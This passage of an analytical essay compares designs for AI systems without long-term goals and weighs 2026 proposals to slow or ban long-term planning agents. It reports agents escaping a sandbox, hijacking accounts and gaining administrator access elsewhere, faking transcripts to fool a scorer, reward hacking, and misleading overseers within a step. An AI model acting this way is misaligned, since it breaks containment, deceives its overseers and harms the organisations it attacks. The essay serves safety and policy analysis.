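In this case the lost 0.6 was reward that the researchers didn't want the model to earn. In other cases MONA would lose performance that people do want. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. With a perfect overseer, MONA would find the best strategy, so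 how much performance it gives up depends on what the overseer fails to see.

The method doesn't stop a trick that works in a single step, including misleading the overseer about that step, and it offers no protection within a step that lasts all day. It also requires approval that doesn't depend on results. When the researchers based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals came back. The experiments with language models had only two steps, and the longer ones used a toy grid, so they are weak evidence about how the method would work for an agent that takes thousands of steps.

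Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of January 2025, because developers could probably detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. That advice should be reconsidered after the July 2026 break-in, which OpenAI discovered only after it had happened.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI has to be one general agent. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service can translate better than any human without having a goal beyond the document. Some of the services would develop new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any single system improving itself.

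For the drug project, one service could search the literature, another could suggest molecules and a third could predict which of them are toxic. A planning service could draw up several plans for the chemists to choose from, without carrying any of them out. If developers train them separately, one service can also check another's work.

Giving each service a bounded task isn't enough, because each of OpenAI's agents had a bounded task in the July incident and they still organised an attack together. The operator also has to control what the services can pass to one another. A service that coordinates all the others for a month is itself a long-term planner.

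### Levels of autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the more control people give up to an AI agent, the greater the risk to people. The paper includes a scale of how much of a program's operation the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls | In the drug project |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarises a paper |
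| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sends a result to the toxicity team or the chemists |
| Tool caller | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Picks a simulation and a molecule to run it on |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | Runs one round of tests after another |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own software for the laboratory's robots |

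"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that developers should avoid the highest level of autonomy, which it defines as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". It argues that semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

The scale is useful because an operator can usually tell where a system falls by reading the program around the model. But it measures control over a program, which isn't the same as danger. The invoice agent wrote and ran its own conversion script, so it would probably count as fully autonomous unless the limits of its sandbox count as predefined constraints. A multi-step agent that can't write code but can send money and email could do more damage than a coding agent in a sealed sandbox. (Mitchell and her co-authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's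 agents attacked about 17 months later.)

### Who holds the plan for the drug project

The designs differ most in where they keep the month's plan and when a person makes a decision.

| Design | Who or what holds the plan | Where a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary long-horizon agent | The agent, in its notes | At the start, and whenever the harness asks for approval |
| Scientist AI as an adviser | The chemists | Before each round of experiments |
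| Scientist AI with a scaffold | Code that people can inspect | When setting the goal and thresholds, and when a forecast crosses one |
| MONA agent | The agent | During training, when an overseer judges each step |
| Bounded services | The chemists, or a coordinating program | When one service hands its work to the next |
| Semi-autonomous agent | Shared between the agent and the chemists | At points fixed in advance |

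The MONA agent could run the whole project without asking anyone, because the human judgment went into its training. This makes it the most convenient of the alternatives, but it also gives people the least opportunity to catch a mistake during the month. Its training wouldn't have to wait for week-long experiments, since the overseer isn't supposed to use their results, but the agent might miss an odd family of molecules that no chemist finds promising.

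Using Scientist AI as an adviser gives people the most control. It also matches the division of labour Zitnik describes, in which scientists choose the experiments while the AI keeps reviewing hypotheses and links each result to the hypothesis behind it.

### A predictor in a loop

One objection is that a good predictor becomes an agent as soon as someone acts on its answers automatically. A LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of a program that rates chess moves. If its top-rated move is played automatically, the program is playing chess, even though nothing inside it has changed.

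The same could happen in the drug project. Suppose a scaffold queries the Predictor for the project's chance of success after each of three actions, and gets 20% for repeating the last test, 35% for hiring a specialist laboratory and 60% for copying a rival's unpublished data. A loop that always picks the action with the highest probability will steal the data. The loop fits the definition of a long-term planning agent even if no part of it wants anything, because it ranks plans by their expected effect on a distant goal.

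Bengio and colleagues concede that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor isn't, but they argue that the goal is then written in code that people can inspect, and that the Predictor has no goal that hiding the harm would serve. If asked whether copying the data would be a crime, it should answer yes, and the guardrail can then block the action. This is an advantage over an agent whose goals are encoded in its weights, where they are hard to read. But the guardrail protects only people who use it and describe the harms they care about well enough. Anyone who has the Predictor's weights could build the loop without a guardrail.

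A guardrail may also be weaker than the agent it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI can't reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful agent, and questions the need for the untrusted agent if the Scientist AI is equally capable. The guardrail could block whatever it can't understand, or it could check proposed actions, which may be easier than checking prompts. With either approach, though, a cautious guardrail will also block some of the unusual work that makes a stronger agent worth having.

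### Does good prediction require goals?

Another worry is that prediction itself may need goal-directed search. To predict whether a molecule will bind to a protein, a system has to choose which possibilities to consider. A network trained hard enough on such problems might develop an internal search process that pursues a goal other than accuracy.

A system can search for an answer without having goals about the world outside the problem. A chess program examines millions of positions and does nothing to stop someone unplugging it. The Explainer also searches, but its statements count only to the extent that the Predictor assigns them probability, and training penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie.

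In their safety case, Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could hold beliefs it never states, and that a hidden search process could give sensible explanations while distorting the few answers that matter for safety. They think this is very unlikely because the distortions would have to be coordinated and would increase the training error. Their reasoning is plausible for harms that need thousands of false answers, but less convincing for a harm that needs only two or three. They exclude such cases by assuming that serious harm takes many errors or very large ones.

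### Whether agents outcompete tools

The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known economic objection to tool AIs in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI gives information and leaves the action to a person, as a map program does when it suggests a route. Branwen argued that agents will win customers because they don't have to wait for a person to act. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data, calculations and experiments learns more than one that only answers questions.

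The past two years have mostly supported Branwen's argument. Developers turned chatbots into agents and trained them on long tasks because that made them more useful.

But the disadvantage of waiting for people depends on how slow the rest of the work is. If the chemists meet for an hour before each of the four rounds, they add four hours to a project of about 670 hours, or 0.6%. Spending two minutes approving each of a coding agent's 500 calls would add about 17 hours to a two-day job. Tools can therefore compete with agents in laboratory science for now, but much less well in software. If robots cut a round of experiments from a week to an hour, the same meetings would double the length of the project, from four hours to eight.

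Branwen's claim about intelligence is harder to answer. The MONA paper acknowledges that its agents will miss some good strategies, and nobody has yet built a Scientist AI to compare with the best agents. Customers may prefer a less capable system where mistakes have serious consequences, but a company racing to improve its models has little reason to.

Scientist AI could be useful even if it doesn't outcompete agents commercially. LawZero expects it to provide guardrails for agentic systems, so companies that run those systems could be customers. This makes adoption more likely, but the long-horizon agents would remain in use, and stopping them would again depend on a second system.

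## Rules on whether such systems may be built

Developers have little commercial reason to choose designs without long-term goals, and no law requires them to. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues proposed that governments forbid the most dangerous kind of design with such goals. In the second half of 2026, after agents had broken into other organisations' systems, people at the leading developers proposed milder rules.

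### The proposed ban

Cohen and colleagues' main proposal in 2024 was that "developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents. Governments would also strictly control the resources needed to build them, and developers would have reporting duties. The ban would cover building as well as release because Cohen and colleagues think nobody can safely test a finished agent of this kind.

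The controls and reports make the ban enforceable. A developer could train a forbidden agent in private but would need a great many chips, so a regulator could look for one by checking who has them. The controls may also have to cover some trained models. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy podcast that someone might take a model that only imitates people and retrain it towards another goal, bringing out abilities it had not used when imitating.

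Cohen expects that some possible long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent". However, nobody knows how to build an agent that could thwart human control but can be relied on not to. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers can show that a particular design is safe.

Cohen suggested identifying "sufficiently capable" agents in two steps. Experts would list the abilities that indicate an agent could escape human control and take over infrastructure. They would then estimate the resources and training needed to produce such an agent, and the law would forbid anyone to run a planning algorithm with that much computing power. Cohen called this measure crude and didn't commit to a number, suggesting a limit of 10 to the "20 something" operations, or perhaps 10 to the "30 something".

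Systems below the limit would be legal, and so would pure imitators of people. An imitator may need to be superhuman at predicting what a person will write, but its writing is only about as effective as that person's. Agents with short-term goals would also fall outside the definition. Cohen has designed one that works with a person in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only its reward in the current episode. The episode ends when the person presses a button to open the door, so nothing the agent causes outside can affect its reward. Cohen admits that confining an agent to a room would be inconvenient for some uses.

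### Would the ban cover the agents of late 2026?

In 2024, Cohen described chatbots as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose ability came from imitating human text. That description no longer fits the leading models well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well after the first, imitative stage of training but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The exemption for imitators therefore wouldn't cover o3 or its successors, although lawyers could still argue about whether anyone had designed them to plan for the long term.

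Whether the July agents count as "sufficiently capable" depends on how the regulator writes the list. They left their sandbox, took over other people's accounts and became administrators on two companies' systems, but they didn't copy their weights, and both companies shut them out. They would not qualify if the list required everything an agent needs to take over infrastructure, but they would if breaking out and gaining access elsewhere were enough.

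A ban could instead be based on computing power. California's law on frontier models applies to those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A ban with the same threshold would probably cover most of today's leading models, along with some from 2025 that had no prospect of seizing control. Cohen accepts such false positives because the proposed ban is meant to apply whenever regulators can't rule out that an agent could escape.

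That standard would be hard for the best current models to meet. In June, METR couldn't put an upper limit on Mythos 5's ability. Today's agents are probably below the level Cohen had in mind, but nobody can measure by how much. Anyone writing a ban on building such systems also has to predict what a training run will produce. With time horizons growing about tenfold in a year, a limit that fits the current models would soon be out of date.

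### The proposals of 2026

The best-known public call for a ban is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It asks for a ban on building superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures.

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, asked for much less. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz's post on the letter points out that this would prepare for a slowdown rather than begin one. The first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Notebookcheck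 adds that the signatories want a slowdown that others can verify. The letter does not specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would decide.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers have to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but outlines legislation with rules on risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators, the use of AI to improve AI, and the overall pace of development.

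*AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes how such rules would work. Developers would assess each frontier model when its training or internal use begins. A government agency, or testers it licenses, would check for dangers including loss of control. The government could block a training run as well as a release if a model reached a capability threshold without safety and security to match. Parekh calls this "close to a license to train", which seems right. It is milder than Cohen's ban because a developer could get permission by improving its safeguards, whereas Cohen doubts that anyone yet knows what adequate safeguards would be.

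Amodei would also legally require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh's earlier article, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment.

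The length of the wait matters most if each model speeds up the development of the next. Suppose the first model takes 90 days to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations would take 90 + 45 + 22.5 + …, or about 180 days. A 14-day wait after each would stretch this to about 320 days, and a 60-day wait to about 780, because the waits would stay the same length however fast the models became. The real delay would be smaller, though, since the developer could keep using the previous model during each wait.

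In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's proposal, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the statement's two principles, as quoted in a commentary by Downes (2026), the limits would evolve, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, but Parekh notes that the statement names no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. A company could therefore judge its own safeguards sufficient and carry on.

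A bill introduced in California on 8 December comes closest to making a slowdown law. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, explain that it would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. From April 2027, such a developer could use only a set share of its computing power for frontier research. It would also have to wait for a set time after last changing a model's weights before using the model to automate that research. (Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors and strongly support it.)

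If the wait starts at the last change, a developer can't avoid it by making many small upgrades. But the developer also has a reason to delay repairing a fault, because the repair would restart the wait.

| Proposal | What triggers a restriction | Who decides | Does it cover internal systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | A long-term planning agent that might be able to escape control, judged by its expected abilities and computing power | Regulators | Yes, because it bans building them |
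| *Pacing the Frontier* | Not specified | Not specified, but the US would support an international effort | Probably, since its subject is automated AI development |
| Amodei | A capability threshold reached without matching safeguards, or a new model about to help build the next | A government agency | Yes, from the start of training |
| Altman and Brockman | An agreed limit on ability, until the developer shows sufficient safeguards | Not specified, so in practice the developers | Probably, since the limits concern how capable AI becomes |
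| SB 27 | Too large a share of computing power going to research, or a model used for research too soon | California, by law | Yes, this is its main purpose |

### Perplexity as a speed limit

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed earlier in November. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th piece of text that actually came next, out of $N$ pieces, then

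$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually track $L$, the pretraining loss.

Under Pachocki's plan, developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss can still measure progress after models have answered all of a benchmark's questions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

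Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica highlights two drawbacks from Anthropic's reply: developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the time to find better training methods.

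A limit on loss alone would not restrict reinforcement learning, because loss doesn't measure that stage of training. Developers would therefore have an incentive to do more of it. This is the more serious problem for long-horizon agents, because reinforcement learning makes them persistent and may also make them seek reward.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading closed models behaved the same way and time horizons slowed in proportion, horizons would double about every seven months instead of every 3.6. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over, and developers under a limit would probably put more effort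 into the remaining methods.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers could also game the measure, for example with a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If 0.5% of the pieces of text in the test contain a Z and the model gives each a probability of one in 500 million, whose natural logarithm is about −20, its loss rises by 0.005 × 20 = 0.1. That would hide nearly eight months of progress at the current pace. An inspector would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than none, as one part of a larger set of rules.

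### The law in force

No law in Europe or the United States bans long-term planning agents. The European Union has the strongest powers designed specifically to regulate AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development.

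The Commission may soon test these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026).

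Their argument has some support in the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could reply that it planned a sandboxed test and that the agents reached the real world by accident. If that reply were accepted, a developer that failed to contain its test would face fewer duties than one that deliberately ran the same test in real-world conditions, which would be a strange result. The exemption is also a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, because OpenAI sells that model to the public.

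Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and to send summaries to the state of their assessments of that risk from using their models internally. The law counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

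Loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and the July break-in caused neither. A model that deceives its developer to get round safeguards can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents faked some transcripts, apparently to fool a scorer, so it is debatable whether the company had to report them. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Both laws rely on disclosure, and neither requires developers to get a licence before training a model.

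The US government has also intervened by restricting access to finished models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The government can evidently impose such restrictions quickly, but they wouldn't have stopped either company from building the models or using them for its own research.

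### Controls on computing power

Most proposals that would stop a system from being built rely at some point on computing power, because it is physical and expensive. Suppose a training run needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations and each chip delivers 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. The run would occupy 30,000 chips for about 96 days and cost around $208 million at $3 per chip per hour. A cluster that size is hard to hide, and few companies make the chips.

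A limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a run that needs 10<sup>27</sup> operations today will need 10<sup>26</sup> in about two years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to computing power as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. A regulator could lower the limit as methods improve, but it would then cover more and more ordinary projects.

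*Position* raises a different problem, which is that some agents gain much of their power from computation while they run. An agent that thinks for longer or tries more approaches can do more without further training. Limits on training don't cover this computation, and limits on use would be much harder to enforce because running a few agents takes only a handful of chips. Controls on computing power are therefore better at preventing people from building a new frontier agent than at limiting the use of one whose weights are already public.

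Governments can also limit research computing without banning any particular model, as SB 27 would. Tadepalli used a formula in which software progress depends on computing raised to the power 0.45. As a rough estimate from that formula, with labour unchanged, halving a developer's research computing would reduce its rate of progress by about 27%, and halving the rate would require cutting the computing by almost 80%. If the limit applies only to the share of computing used for research, a company that doubles its total number of chips can do as much research with half of them as it did before with all of them.

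### Whether anyone could check

Even a precise limit is of little use if developers can break it unnoticed. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but the same machines can either serve customers or train a forbidden agent. To tell which, inspectors would need to see records of what the machines had run, and those records contain some of the company's most valuable secrets.

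Developers have offered some ways to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to have independent evaluators monitor these measures from inside the company. This would be much better than relying on press releases. But evaluators need access that the company can't withdraw when the results are embarrassing, and no voluntary arrangement can guarantee that.

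Checking is even harder across borders. Cohen suggests treaties with verification, and restricting access to the necessary hardware for countries that won't agree to them. Amodei's November essay welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could help the two governments manage an AI's escape, but neither could use it to check what the other is training.

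### Competition between companies and countries

A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement that a slowdown may be needed and that no lab can risk starting one. A national law largely solves this problem among companies in the same country, which is a better reason to legislate than doubt about the companies' sincerity. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki, for one, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing responsibly at full speed for much longer.

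The strongest objection to a ban is that a national law doesn't bind other countries. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If American developers had a six-month lead and foreign developers didn't slow down, a legal wait of 75 days per generation would use up 150 days, most of the lead, over two generations. An outright ban would use up the whole lead in six months.

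The usual reply is chip controls, because they slow rivals too. Since 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres, even those outside China, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such computing power entirely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three further bills on chips that Amodei supports. Such controls could slow rivals enough to allow a wait of a few months. They are less likely to protect a ban lasting years, because they give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and a ban that long would need China's agreement.

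### What a delay would cost

If long-horizon agents would speed up medical research, banning them would lead to deaths that earlier cures would have prevented. Amodei mentions in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. The designs that remain legal under Cohen's proposal could do some of the same medical research, but probably more slowly.

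Whether a delay is justified despite these deaths depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose a million people would die because a one-year delay makes cures arrive later, and the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The delay would then save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 8,000. Supporters of a ban therefore don't need to think catastrophe is likely, but they do need to show that the delay would make the eventual system safer. If nobody learned how to build such agents safely during that year, or a less careful developer took the lead, the same million people would die and the delay might not save anyone.

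Cohen and Amodei disagree about whether powerful AI can be built safely. Amodei believes it can, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Cohen sees no roadmap for safely building agents that could thwart human control. If Amodei is right, waiting a few months between model generations may be enough and a ban would waste years, but if Cohen is right, waiting would only postpone the danger.

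### Rules written by the companies

The political scientist Dave Karpf objects to letting the industry design its own restraints. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. His newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to bank supervisors, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

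Karpf wrote this in September, and the November outline partly addresses it by giving an agency the power to block training. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company trying to shield itself would be unlikely to ask for either, though a leading company may still shape the details to suit itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proposals have been poorly received outside the company.

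How much a rule favours the leading companies depends on its form. Large companies can more easily afford licences with high fixed costs, though a threshold like SB 27's $1 billion in research spending would exempt small companies. A capability limit that applies to every company favours the leader's competitors, because it stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. Companies are most likely to capture a regulator when it decides what counts as an adequate safeguard, since they have most of the relevant experts and data. The regulator could reduce this risk by hiring its own technical staff and publishing the evidence behind each decision, but companies can pay such staff far more.
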